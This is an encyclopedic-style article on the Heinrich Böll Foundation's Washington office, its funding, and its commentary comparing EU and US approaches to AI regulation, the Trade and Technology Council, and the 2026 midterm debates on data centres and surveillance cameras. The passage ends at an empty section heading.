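# The Heinrich Böll Foundation's Washington office on AI and transatlantic technology policy

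## The Washington office and its digital policy programme

The Heinrich Böll Foundation (Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung) is the political foundation affiliated with the German Green Party. It is named after the novelist and Nobel laureate Heinrich Böll, is based in Berlin and has more than 30 offices around the world. The Washington, DC office covers the United States, Canada and what the foundation calls "Global Dialogue". Its work includes a small technology policy programme that compares how the European Union and the United States treat artificial intelligence (AI), online platforms and data. Until 2024 the programme mainly argued that the two sides should shape AI rules together. Since then it has argued that Europe should reduce its dependence on US technology companies.

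### What a German political foundation is

A German political foundation is a non-profit body that is close to one political party but legally separate from it, and is funded mostly with public money. It holds seminars, publishes studies, awards scholarships and works abroad. Despite the name, these foundations usually take the legal form of an association, as the European philanthropy network Philea notes in *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024). The Böll foundation is a tax-exempt association registered with a Berlin district court.

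The foundation's income comes almost entirely from the state. According to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Annual Report* (2025), revenue in 2024 was €97.9 million, of which about 66 percent was public money for particular projects and about 34 percent was general funding. Third parties contributed 0.25 percent. The association's own income, from membership fees, donations and a training academy, was roughly €181,000.

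The right-wing party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) sued because its own foundation received no funding, and the courts had to consider how close a political foundation is to its party. In *State funding of political foundations must be based on a separate act* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court held that the two share a "special closeness" even where they keep the required legal and organisational distance. They have people and basic convictions in common. The court reasoned that a foundation chooses its own subjects but approaches them in a way that reflects the party's values, so its seminars and research help the party compete. Federal funding for all the political foundations came to about €660 million in 2019, and *Sparpotenziale bei der Finanzierung parteinaher Stiftungen* (2023), from the taxpayers' institute DSi, put the public money they received in 2023 at about €697 million.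 The court concluded that parliament could not go on distributing such large amounts through the yearly budget alone and had to pass a separate law.

Parliament did so in November 2023, with the support of every parliamentary group except the AfD (Frymark 2023). The statute, *Gesetz zur Finanzierung politischer Stiftungen aus dem Bundeshaushalt* (Bundesministerium der Justiz 2023), requires foundations to be independent of their parties, both legally and in practice. Each party may recognise only one foundation. To qualify for money, a foundation must actively support the democratic constitutional order, and its party must normally have entered the Bundestag, the federal parliament, as a full parliamentary group for at least three consecutive terms. The state divides most of the funds according to the parties' results in the last four federal elections, so one bad election reduces a foundation's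 share only gradually. The statute names the Böll Foundation as the Greens' foundation.

The German government does not direct the work either. Answering a parliamentary question from the AfD, it stated that the foundations act with its consent and financial support but not on its behalf, and that they choose their own projects (*Auslandsaktivitäten politischer Stiftungen aus Deutschland*, Bundestag, 2025). A paper from the Washington office is therefore neither a Green Party position nor a German government one, though it is fair to expect a Green outlook in it.

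### The office in Washington

The Washington office is a separate organisation under US law. It has 501(c)(3) status, which exempts charitable and educational bodies from income tax and bars them from campaigning for candidates. On its *Who we are* page, the office describes itself as "affiliated with, but independent of, the German Green Party". The foundation's newer *About Us* page gives the office's purpose as shaping multilateral processes and strengthening the relationship between the United States and Europe.

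In 2025 the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's Washington website listed six programmes. Democracy, climate and environmental policy, and foreign and security policy were under the heading "transatlantic", while digital policy, development policy and international climate finance were under "global". Much of the digital programme's work is about the EU and the United States, but it also covers Africa, Asia and Latin America.

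The whole office is small, with revenue of $1.78 million in 2024, all of it from contributions, according to the US tax filings that the news organisation ProPublica collects under *Heinrich Boell Foundation*. Revenue was $1.44 million in 2011, and its highest level since then was $1.90 million in 2023. Two officers received a total of $204,640 in 2024, while the director, Hannah Winnick, drew no salary from the US organisation. The filings probably understate what the office costs, because the Berlin accounts include the management of foreign offices in the headquarters' own personnel expenses.

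The German government's answer to the Bundestag lists €3,405,515 for the foundation's work on North America and transatlantic relations from 2023 to 2025, or about €1.1 million a year. The Hanns-Seidel-Stiftung, which is close to Bavaria's Christian Social Union, had €1.86 million for its North American programme over the same three years. In the foreword to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), its presidents, Imme Scholz and Jan Philipp Albrecht, write of shrinking resources and of concentrating on fields where the foundation can achieve most.

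Neither the German nor the American accounts list a separate figure for digital policy. The €3.4 million may not cover all of the digital programme, because the office treats it as global rather than transatlantic.

### From digitalisation to digital governance

Sabine Muscat led the technology programme from 2018 to 2023. She had previously been Asia editor and then Washington correspondent of the *Financial Times Deutschland*, and a freelance editor for a China research institute in Berlin. Her profile, *Sabine Muscat*, on the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's Brussels site, describes the programme's aim in those years as dialogue on a "sustainable, inclusive and democratic digital transformation".

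The work was previously called Technology and Economic Transformation and emphasised the economy. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's page *Technology & Economic Transformation* contrasts the disruption of industries, labour markets and social relations with the promise of green technologies, new growth sectors and faster scientific discovery. The articles there also cover both benefits and problems. Muscat and Zora Siebert, a colleague from the Brussels office, argued that AI could make roads safer and less congested, but that linking cars to each other and to infrastructure creates new problems of IT security and data protection. Marc Winkelmann looked at re-using data for the public good. Most of the data the world accumulates each year lies unused, although it could serve public health and the environment, and people who want to share or donate data still face many hurdles. Felix Franz went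 to California to see whether robotic doctors and coding camps for homeless people were a serious answer to inequality or "just a pipe dream".

Some of the early pieces were more openly Green. In March 2019 the Washington office published two articles on what digital policy could take from Green politics. Ellen Ueberschär, then one of the foundation's presidents, described the EU's data protection law as a victory for citizens and a Green success. Her claim had some basis, since Albrecht, who is now a president of the foundation, had steered the law through the European Parliament as a Green member. Malte Spitz, a German Green politician, argued that societies could learn from environmental policy how to govern digital life, through clear regulation, incentives for innovation and well-equipped citizens.

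"Digital classrooms", a dossier of April 2021, compared schools in the United States and Germany during the pandemic, when teachers struggled with unequal access to lessons and with pupils' privacy. It appears in the *Digitalization* section of the Berlin headquarters' website. Two weeks after it came out, the Washington office published an interview about the EU's draft law on AI. The interview dealt with regulating AI itself, whereas the earlier article on cars had presented AI as a useful technology with side effects.

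Drew Mitnick, a lawyer with a background in human rights activism, took over in 2023. He focuses on privacy, cybersecurity and freedom of expression, and early in his career he worked on a class action for African gold mine workers. According to his profile, *Drew Mitnick*, which the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's Warsaw office has republished, the programme still promotes transatlantic dialogue on the digital transformation. It also works to "advance norms and standards for digital governance", so that technology supports growth and innovation without harming people or the environment. This differs only modestly from Muscat's wording, but it fits the work's shift from the effects of digital technology on economies towards the rules that should govern it.

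Muscat moved to Brussels as a consultant and kept writing for the foundation's office there. Her later articles, such as one from October 2024 on the United Nations and digital governance, are therefore the Brussels office's work rather than Washington's. The Berlin headquarters also has its own digital policy division.

### Papers, tours and fellowships

The Washington programme's page lists Mitnick as its only staff member, and much of the work involves arranging for other people to write, travel and speak. The office commissions papers, including one on the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), the forum in which the EU and the United States coordinated trade and technology policy from 2021 to 2024. It also holds public events, such as one in 2025 on Europe's reliance on US technology. Mitnick and his colleagues write short commentaries, which sister offices share with European readers.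 For example, the foundation's Brussels site carries a piece he wrote with Teresa Eder in September 2025.

Each year since 2020, the Washington and Berlin offices have run a study tour of North America called "Grow the Future" for eight to ten people aged 21 to 35, mostly from Germany. The subject changes each year. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's Washington site describes the 2025 subject as an ["alliance against tech authoritarianism"]. The call for the following year, the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Grow the Future 2026* (2026), describes a week in Arizona and California on the politics of AI data centers, with visits to Indigenous communities, utilities, state lawmakers, activists and technology companies. The foundation pays for flights and accommodation, and expects participants to share what they learn with their own networks.

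The office's best-documented activity is the Transatlantic Media Fellowship, which pays journalists to report from the other side of the Atlantic. The 2018 call, which New York University's journalism school posted as the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Transatlantic Media Fellowship*, offered $3,500 for a five-day trip and covered climate, democracy and foreign policy. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Call for Applications* (2020) offered the same stipend but listed technology and digital policy as a fourth field.

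In 2025, the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's Washington office offered $4,000 to fellows who travelled and $1,500 to those who worked by video call, according to its website. Applicants had to live in the United States, Canada or Germany, except that journalists in Africa, Asia and Latin America could apply under a separate strand on development and digital policy. The suggested digital topics included disinformation, surveillance, data flows between the EU and the United States, and competition with China. AI appeared by name only in the separate strand, which listed AI's ecological and climate impacts as an example. Fellows had to submit a draft by mid-October and publish by the end of the year, at least on the foundation's website. The programme thus gets original reporting for a few thousand dollars a story, including Winkelmann's and Franz's articles.

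A second fellowship, led by the Brussels office with Washington as its partner, pays for reporting on climate disinformation. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Climate disinformation media fellowship 2025* (2025), the third round, invited research on climate denial, the ties between large technology companies and the obstruction of climate policy, and people who counter false claims.

It is hard to tell whether the programme's work changes policy. There are no public figures for its budget, readership or event attendance, and no public evidence that it has changed a legislator's or official's decision. The Brussels and Warsaw offices have republished its material, but this shows only that the material circulates within the foundation.

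### The laws at issue

Four EU laws come up repeatedly in the programme's work. All are regulations, so they apply directly in every member state.

- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in application since 2018, governs how companies and public bodies may collect and use personal data.
- The Digital Services Act (DSA) lays down how online platforms must handle illegal content and, for the very largest, the systemic risks that their services create. An analysis of February 2025 on the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's Washington site adds that it seeks to strengthen users' rights.
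- The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is about market power. It places special duties on the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, and forbids them, for instance, to rank their own services above those of competitors.
- The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few uses outright, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves most systems largely alone.

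In late 2026 the AI Act applies only in part. The bans took effect in February 2025, and the duties for makers of general-purpose models in August 2025. Under the original timetable, most of the high-risk rules were to follow in August 2026 and the rest a year later, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates. In a February 2026 analysis on the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's Brussels site, Sophie al Mutawaly wrote that the EU was "scaling back" the act.

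The American measure that the programme has most often compared with the AI Act is President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, issued when Congress had passed no comparable law. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It rests on powers that the Constitution or existing statutes already give the president, so it can do little to create new duties for private companies. Mitnick pointed out the difference in form and enforcement authority between the order and the AI Act in a November 2023 analysis, which the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's Brussels office published. An executive order is also easy to undo. Donald Trump revoked Biden's on his first day back in office, in January 2025, whereas changing the AI Act requires the European Parliament and the member states' governments to agree on an amending law.

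## The case for EU–US cooperation on AI rules

Until 2024 the Washington office argued that the EU and the United States wanted much the same things from AI regulation and differed mainly in their legal means. The argument, pieced together from several short pieces, starts from harms that worry both governments: discrimination, surveillance, deception and unsafe systems. The AI Act leaves most uses of AI unrestricted, and existing American law already covers some of the conduct that the act restricts, so the two sides differ less in substance than in form. The same companies also sell in both markets. If officials agree on technical standards and on how to test AI systems, their different laws can work side by side, and other countries are more likely to follow.

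### Three interviews

The European Commission presented its draft of the AI Act in April 2021. Eight days later, the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's Washington site published *It doesn't have fundamental rights front and center*, an interview by the journalist Angela Chen with Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil rights groups. Chander said the draft put the needs of businesses before those of people. It governed relations between the companies that develop AI and the companies and public authorities that use it, but did not set out people's rights if a system wrongly profiled them. Its ban on facial recognition in public places had exceptions for counter-terrorism and for a list of serious crimes that ran from murder to "swindling". The draft also let developers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, and Chander asked why anyone would trust firms to check high-risk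 systems they profit from.

She also wanted a complete ban on predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crime. She argued that such systems operate in a society with deep racial and class inequality, and that no correction of the data would stop them from producing discriminatory results. She drew on American experience, which European campaigners treated as "foresight" of what could happen in Europe. Three weeks later, *Automating Bias?* (Chen and Chander, 2021) brought the conversation to readers of the *Green European Journal*.

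The final law, adopted in 2024, met some of these objections. It bans systems that use biometric data to sort people by race, and it bans predictions of individual crime based solely on profiling. It also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. However, most makers of high-risk systems still assess themselves. Chander's criticism makes it harder to present the EU as protecting rights and the United States as protecting business, though she did not argue for transatlantic cooperation.

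The claim that the EU and the United States are close on AI rules comes from Jessica Newman, who led the AI Security Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley. Ekaterina Venkina, one of the office's media fellows, interviewed her in *Artificial Intelligence*. The interview first ran in German on the site BigData-Insider in November 2021. Newman had called talk of a regulatory gulf "excessive and counterproductive". She said the draft AI Act was not extreme, because it banned only a few uses and left most to voluntary guidelines. In the United States, many cities had already banned police from using real-time biometric surveillance, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, had indicated that its laws covered AI products. She accepted that Europe had stricter privacy laws.

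Newman put most of her hopes in shared standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology was writing a risk management framework for AI, which she expected to give companies a common language, and the EU was following the work. The United States and Germany had both endorsed the OECD's AI principles, and the new Trade and Technology Council gave the US and the EU a forum for coordination. But she thought it was hard to hold developers to the standards for ethical AI, and that the Global South had too little part in writing them.

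In *We need to be careful what we optimize our AI systems for*, Venkina (2022) spoke to Mark Nitzberg, executive director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on demonstrably safe AI systems. Nitzberg worried most that algorithms optimise for the goals of the company that runs them and treat the user as secondary. He wanted standards and oversight bodies for algorithms, as in other areas of engineering, and a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. He recalled that German politicians had been among the first to visit Silicon Valley and Berkeley with questions about standards for self-driving cars. He also thought that the United States and Europe both had to work out how to stay independent in making the next generation of AI chips, and called this a transatlantic task.

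Newman and Nitzberg were giving expert opinions, not research findings. One weakness in Newman's argument is that she compared a proposed EU-wide law with city ordinances and an agency's statement of intent. An EU regulation binds all 27 member states, while a city's ban applies only within that city and an agency's intentions can change with its leadership.

### Mitnick on the Biden executive order

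Ten days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's Washington site published Mitnick's *What Europe should know about the new US AI policy* (2023), which compared the order with the EU's AI Act. The EU institutions were still negotiating the act's final text. Mitnick wrote that the two measures targeted many of the same risks and that the EU and the United States could now work together on implementation.

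He began with what each measure demanded of companies. The EU was preparing to ban some uses, such as manipulative AI that distorts people's behaviour and social scoring that leads to unfavourable treatment. The order banned no technology but required the organisations behind some of the most powerful systems to share their safety test results with the government. Biden could impose this duty without Congress because he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The duty initially applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Unlike a ban on social scoring, which applies even to a simple program, the reporting duty depends on how powerful a model is, regardless of its use.

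Mitnick acknowledged the gap in enforcement. The order divided the work among many agencies, which might carry it out differently, and much of the work consisted of studies and non-binding standards. Because the FTC was an independent agency, Biden could only encourage it to use its existing powers against harms from AI. The order set no fines of its own, while under the AI Act as adopted, a company that breaks one of the bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

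On privacy, Mitnick noted that AI models use personal data and can help advertisers target people more precisely. The United States had no general privacy law like the GDPR, and the order could only expand the federal government's own use of privacy principles and privacy-enhancing technologies. He hoped it might remind Congress of the issue.

Mitnick was similarly cautious about synthetic images, video and sound. The European Commission was already using the Digital Services Act to address such content, and had warned the platform X about manipulated images in the early days of the war in the Middle East. The United States had no comparable national law, so the order promoted watermarking, which embeds a signal in AI-generated content that software can detect. Mitnick pointed out that much synthetic content would still go unlabelled. The final AI Act goes further than the order by requiring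 makers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form.

One of Mitnick's two criticisms of both sides was that they were paying too little attention to AI's environmental damage. The order supported using AI to cope with climate change, but running AI models takes a great deal of energy and releases carbon, and mining materials for the hardware does further damage. The AI Act contained some transparency requirements. As adopted, it requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' known or estimated energy consumption but does not limit it.

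The Global South was adopting AI systems but had less opportunity to shape the rules for them. The order committed the United States to bringing AI principles into its development work, but as an executive action it could not commit new money. Mitnick wanted the EU and the United States to help more women and more people from the Global South take part in developing AI and in the growing market for it.

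### How much the two sides had in common

Mitnick concluded that the two sides "have more in common than not on AI". Some of his evidence is weak. He cited a meeting in Britain in November 2023, at which Germany, the United States and the EU agreed to work together on problems such as human rights and fairness. China joined the same agreement, so it does not show any special closeness between Washington and Brussels. He also mentioned that both sides were subsidising domestic production of microchips. These similar policies also make them rivals for the same factories, and Mitnick conceded that the order would not resolve any trade tensions.

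Other work supports the claim better, at least about aims. The Center for American Progress' *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape* says Biden's policy was based on the conviction that innovation should not come at the expense of fairness, privacy and human rights. His administration relied mainly on existing laws and on voluntary commitments from 15 leading technology companies, consistent with a long American reluctance to regulate technology directly.

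Public opinion does not seem to divide the two sides much either. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *How Wide is the Atlantic* (2026) reports on a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about AI in the military and in policing. Germans and Americans gave broadly similar answers, and both groups rated most uses above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. Resistance was clearest to weapons that select and kill people without human control. The survey covered only these two fields, so it provides little evidence about attitudes to AI in others, such as hiring.

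Alisha Chhangani and Kumar (2025) found in *What drives the divide in transatlantic AI strategy?* that, even with Trump in office, the EU and the United States shared broad objectives: building up their own AI capabilities, staying ahead technologically and managing risks. But they increasingly disagreed about how to achieve them. Objectives this broad are compatible with almost any policy. The choice of legal means matters more than Mitnick's formula suggests, because it determines whether a company faces a fine and whether a rule survives a change of government.

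### The 2024 election and the end of the order

A month before the presidential election, the Berlin headquarters organised an online discussion of what the vote would mean for digital policy. Mitnick moderated, and the guest was Darrell West, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution who studies AI, media and democracy. *America votes* (2024), the Heinrich Böll Foundation's announcement of the event on 2 October, expressed concern about disinformation, because this was the first presidential election since the release of ChatGPT, and about the computing power that AI requires. It also noted both camps' personal links to the technology industry. Kamala Harris had begun her career near Silicon Valley, and Donald Trump's running mate, JD Vance, had close ties to the investor Peter Thiel. The announcement left open whether the election would lead to new transatlantic cooperation or new conflicts.

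The United States and Europe soon clashed over technology rules. Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, ending the duty to report safety tests. The next month the United States and Britain rejected the final declaration of an AI summit in Paris, although it only acknowledged a need for cooperation on AI governance, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Regulate or stagnate*. Vance called the AI Act "excessive", according to an opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025). The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee accused Europe of using its rules on online content for censorship.

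Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Its 90 recommendations included building data centres faster, cutting environmental rules, exporting more American AI and overriding restrictive state laws. The Washington think tank CEPA described the plan as a sharp reversal of Biden's attempt to put guardrails around an unpredictable technology.

Mitnick wrote about "the US", but most of his evidence concerned one administration's policy. His claim was reasonable for the Biden government and the European Commission of 2023, but it did not hold for the next US administration, which disagreed with Brussels about whether many of the rules should exist. Mitnick recognized that the order was weak on enforcement but did not discuss how easily a successor could revoke it.

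In December 2025 Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which aims to block state AI laws that the administration considers onerous. It sets up a task force to challenge these laws in court, for instance by arguing that they interfere with interstate commerce or violate free speech by forcing companies to disclose information. Many legal experts expect the order itself to face challenges, because only Congress can override state law, as the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* explains. Even so, the order may discourage states from legislating.

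The order singles out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, on the grounds that the law could make AI models give false answers. Mitnick had counted discrimination among the harms on which the EU and the Biden administration agreed.

Some state lawmakers did not share the White House's view of Europe. Shortly before Trump signed the order, a group of them visited Brussels on a study tour. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, they were interested in new AI rules on both sides of the Atlantic, and their discussions suggested that the idea that America innovates while Europe regulates is too simple.

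### Federal policy in late 2026

The federal government still has no general AI law, but it has moved back towards oversight of the most powerful models. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess such models before release (Claire Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, *Scientific American*, 2026). The Axios article *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* attributes the change to rapid growth in what AI models can do.

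The administration finalised a testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI head Sam Altman confirmed that officials had reviewed the company's Astra model under the voluntary process.

Trump's scheme resembles the part of Biden's order that Mitnick contrasted with the EU's bans. It goes further in one respect, because officials may examine a model themselves, while Biden's order required companies to hand over their own test results. But companies may refuse, and outsiders cannot check what the tests cover. The scheme also omits much of what concerned Mitnick in 2023, including privacy, the Global South and the climate.

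Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, has nevertheless argued much as the office once did. At a G20 meeting in North Carolina in September 2026, she said that the two sides often end up addressing very similar concerns, though the United States tends to do so through court cases. She added that the EU was working on its own framework for testing models before release and discussing the subject with its G7 partners. The Axios report *EU tech chief* (2026) also says that the Trump administration urged other countries at the same meeting not to copy Europe's approach. Elon Musk told the audience that new technologies were "generally default illegal" in the EU. Virkkunen has an interest in playing down the conflict, but the two governments are again working on the same problem, at least when it comes to testing advanced models.

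Hailey Bullis counted dozens of AI bills in both chambers of Congress in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan presented a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

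Senate negotiators were working on a stricter bill by September. Alina Maria Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but also override state laws. A power to keep a model off the market would bring American law closer to the EU's than anything in Biden's order.

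### The 2026 midterms

Mitnick wrote about American technology policy again in *Von KI bis Flock-Kameras*, a German article published on the website of the Heinrich Böll Foundation's Berlin headquarters on 2 November 2026, the day before the midterm elections. This time he wrote more about voters and state governments than about federal policy. He reported that trust in Silicon Valley was low and that people in many places had reacted strongly to the visible effects of AI, above all to data centres.

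AI investment was driving growth on the American markets, yet candidates of both parties campaigned against the industry. According to Mitnick, this was because the debate about existential risk from AI had reached the general public, there were signs that AI was affecting young people's job prospects, and data centres were helping to push up energy prices as supply could not keep pace with demand. In 2023 he had treated AI's energy use mainly as a climate problem that policymakers neglected. By 2026 it had become a political issue because people saw its effect on their electricity bills.

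State governments responded first, with Democratic-led New York and Republican-led Texas restricting the construction of new data centres. Trump continued to support rapid expansion, citing competition with China. The federal environmental agency planned to make construction easier and limit public participation in permits. The House of Representatives passed a bill with broad bipartisan support to protect consumers from higher energy prices. Advocacy groups doubted that the federal plans would achieve much.

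Candidates of both parties also promised to restrict police use of Flock cameras, which use AI to track vehicles across the country. Police consider the cameras invaluable for fighting crime, while some critics consider them unconstitutional, warrantless mass surveillance, as PBS News' *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target* (2026) reports. In Michigan, Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed released a video linking his opponent to the cameras, according to Axios' *Flock camera backlash adds fuel to midterm anti-AI frenzy* (2026).

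Mitnick did not expect far-reaching federal rules soon. He saw some early change, such as a child safety settlement between Meta and a bipartisan group of state attorneys general, but thought it unclear whether the attention in the campaign would lead to binding rules. Regulating AI or data centres had support in both parties, but that support could weaken if party leaders pressed for a common line. The German Marshall Fund's *Making AI—and Making It Work for All* describes the same divisions. On the right, a group led by Steve Bannon wants mandatory testing and government approval of dangerous models, which the White House opposes. On the left, the Democratic governors of Michigan and Pennsylvania are seeking AI investment, while Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, has called for a moratorium on data centres.

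He may have overestimated how much technology mattered to the vote as a whole. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Lisa Klaassen, Kate Klonick and Athena Smith (2026) write that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaigns. They still think the result could be a turning point, because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. They say this could bring a federal standard for AI, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe, though the states will keep their differing laws. Any new federal law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

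## The Trade and Technology Council and trade rules for technology

The Trade and Technology Council gave the EU and the Biden administration a regular forum for the kind of AI cooperation the Washington office favoured. Jessica Newman pointed to it in her 2021 interview for the office. The office's January 2025 paper on the council covers climate and trade but not the council's technology work.

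### How the council worked

The European Commission proposed the council because it feared a second Trump term and wanted to keep channels to Washington open without the high stakes of a free trade deal. The first Trump administration ignored the invitation, according to CEPA. Biden accepted it in spring 2021, and the two sides launched the council that June.

The United States and the EU wanted different things from the Trade and Technology Council. In *The US-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2023), an assessment for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, Andrea Rodríguez and Frances Burwell explain that the United States had no settled technology policy yet and mainly hoped to repair relations and win European help against China. The EU hoped to reduce trade tensions and find common approaches to green and digital policy.

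Ten working groups of officials covered subjects such as technology standards, clean technology, data governance, export controls and supply chains. Ministers and commissioners met six times, from Pittsburgh in September 2021 to Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024. The chairs included US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice president for digital policy.

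The council could not conclude binding agreements, and each side kept full control of its own laws. American officials therefore had little chance of using it to change the Digital Services Act or the Digital Markets Act, which they at first saw as trade barriers. Their view softened as they recognised shared aims such as protecting children online, according to *Lessons from the TTC for Europe's Foreign Economic Policy* (2025), a study by the French think tank Institut Montaigne that draws on interviews with participants in Brussels.

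### What it produced on AI

The council's main result on AI was a joint roadmap, issued at its third meeting, in College Park, Maryland, in December 2022. The roadmap set out work on common definitions, existing and emerging risks, and technical standards. Officials were to agree on compatible meanings for basic words such as "risk", "harm", "bias", "robustness" and "safety". They were also to study existing standards and build a shared collection of methods for measuring whether an AI system is trustworthy.

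Definitions matter because the AI Act and the voluntary American risk management framework are both based on risk. If the two define it differently, a company may have to test and document the same product twice.

Rodríguez and Burwell counted the roadmap and the council's support for a declaration on keeping the internet open and free as the council's first two successes. But they found few specifics in the roadmap, which contained praise for cooperation on international standards and no commitments from either side. They also thought it might have come too late. EU governments adopted their position on the AI Act that same month, so in practice EU law would define risk.

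The council's later results were also modest. In *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), the Polish foreign policy institute PISM credits the council with bringing the two sides' AI terminology closer together. Officials also held early talks on a code of conduct for AI.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued export controls on advanced AI chips and AI models without first coordinating with the EU through the council. The rule gave ten EU countries, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, fairly easy access to American technology and set tighter limits for the other 17. The Trump administration later dropped the rule. Institut Montaigne sees the episode as a sign that even Biden put supremacy over China in AI ahead of European unity.

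The council achieved more on economic security. It helped the two sides coordinate export restrictions against Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and set up an early warning system for semiconductor supply disruptions. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Adaptation or Atrophy?* likewise finds it effective on Russia sanctions and economic security measures aimed at China, but less impressive on trade and green technology.

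### The January 2025 paper

Ellie Belton and Max Gruenig's *The Future of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council* (2025) appeared in the month Trump returned to office. Belton and Gruenig both work for E3G, a climate think tank. The foundation and E3G had tested the paper's scenarios at workshops in Washington and Brussels with people from think tanks, universities, business associations and government. The contact for the paper is the head of the office's climate programme, not Drew Mitnick. The paper ends with a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the office's views.

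The paper covers climate outcomes in the trade part of the council's work and leaves the technology workstreams outside its scope. Yet it concludes that the council was most successful on technology, citing joint principles on AI; work on semiconductors, investment screening and export controls; the talks on an AI code of conduct; and a common vision for 6G mobile networks. It finds no similar results on trade.

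They judge the council's record on technology largely by what ministers announced at its six meetings, which probably makes that record look better than it was. One European official told Institut Montaigne that each session produced "politically correct statements, but little substantive progress", and the think tank found that the frequent summits created pressure to show results, some of which were cosmetic.

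#### Why green trade stalled

Belton and Gruenig trace most of the failures on climate to two laws. The first, the EU's carbon border levy, charges importers of goods such as steel for the emissions from making them. The charge depends on the emissions per unit, the quantity and the EU's carbon price, minus any carbon price already paid where the goods were made. The United States has no federal carbon price to subtract, so American producers can reduce the charge only by cutting the emissions from production. The EU objected to the second law, Biden's Inflation Reduction Act, which reserved some green tax credits for products with enough local content.

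The disputes also affected other talks. Negotiators wanted a deal on sustainable steel and aluminium that would remove tariffs, cut emissions and counter Chinese overcapacity. Washington proposed tariffs that rose with a product's carbon intensity, along with criteria to exclude producers in countries like China. The EU rejected the proposal as discriminatory under world trade rules. A separate agreement on critical minerals stalled in October 2023 over American inspections of mines and processing centres. The two sides had no shared method for measuring the carbon in a product, so they could not agree on what counted as "green".

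The paper also blames the council's design. The council covered too many subjects and did not consistently involve outside groups. Its successes on climate were small: an initiative on sustainable trade and a joint catalogue of good practice in green public procurement.

#### Three scenarios

In the cooperation scenario, both sides compromise because they see more benefit in working together than in racing each other. Cooperation could be shallow, with officials only sharing information, or deep enough to create joint standards and a transatlantic market for green goods. The deep version would need permanent staff and a new mandate, and could in effect be a trade agreement. The paper describes cooperation as unlikely unless the EU could tie it to American security interests.

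The middle scenario is called "coordination" in the summary and "competition" in the main text. In it, the EU and the United States keep their different approaches but pursue some common goals, much as they did under Biden. They might compete in clean technology while working together on China, or recognise each other's standards as equivalent. Most workshop participants believed Trump's government would accept some coordination if it brought concrete gains on China or the trade balance. Such deals would probably be temporary, which could make the council unstable.

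The chaos scenario, which Belton and Gruenig call "highly plausible", ends with conflict and the council's collapse. They describe three routes to it: an abrupt end in 2025, a slow decline with fewer and narrower meetings, or a demotion from ministers to civil servants. They do not consider demotion the worst outcome, since officials would at least keep talking.

#### Recommendations

Belton and Gruenig advised both governments to keep the council flexible, cut its administrative burden and start with the easier tasks, such as making data on products' emissions compatible, developing green public procurement and reducing dependence on China for clean technology. They argued that the council had to show businesses a clear benefit, because shared values might no longer be enough. Civil society groups on both sides, they said, should press for the council's survival and could draw up a joint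 mandate for it. They also suggested a parallel track for US states and EU member states, or for business leaders.

Much of this advice depended on an American government that wanted the council to continue. The authors knew that Trump was unlikely to pursue climate action for its own sake, so they proposed presenting it as a by-product of energy security and domestic manufacturing. Their advice left the largest disputes, over steel and the carbon levy, mostly unresolved. They saw the council as a place for cooperation, not negotiation, and expected progress mainly where the two sides already agreed.

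In 2023, Rodríguez and Burwell had similarly described the council's results on digital policy as mixed. They said it worked best on new technologies that neither side had yet regulated, while the businesses and other groups whose support it needed wanted it to settle disputes over existing rules. They went further than Belton and Gruenig, arguing that the council should take on regulatory differences or risk losing that support. They wanted it to treat AI as the test case, starting with whether its definitions fitted the AI Act's idea of high risk. They also called for ambitious new projects, such as a common approach to governing satellites in low orbit. The European Policy Centre's work on the project had support from Boeing and a Swedish business federation, while E3G campaigns on climate, which may partly explain the different priorities.

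### What became of the council

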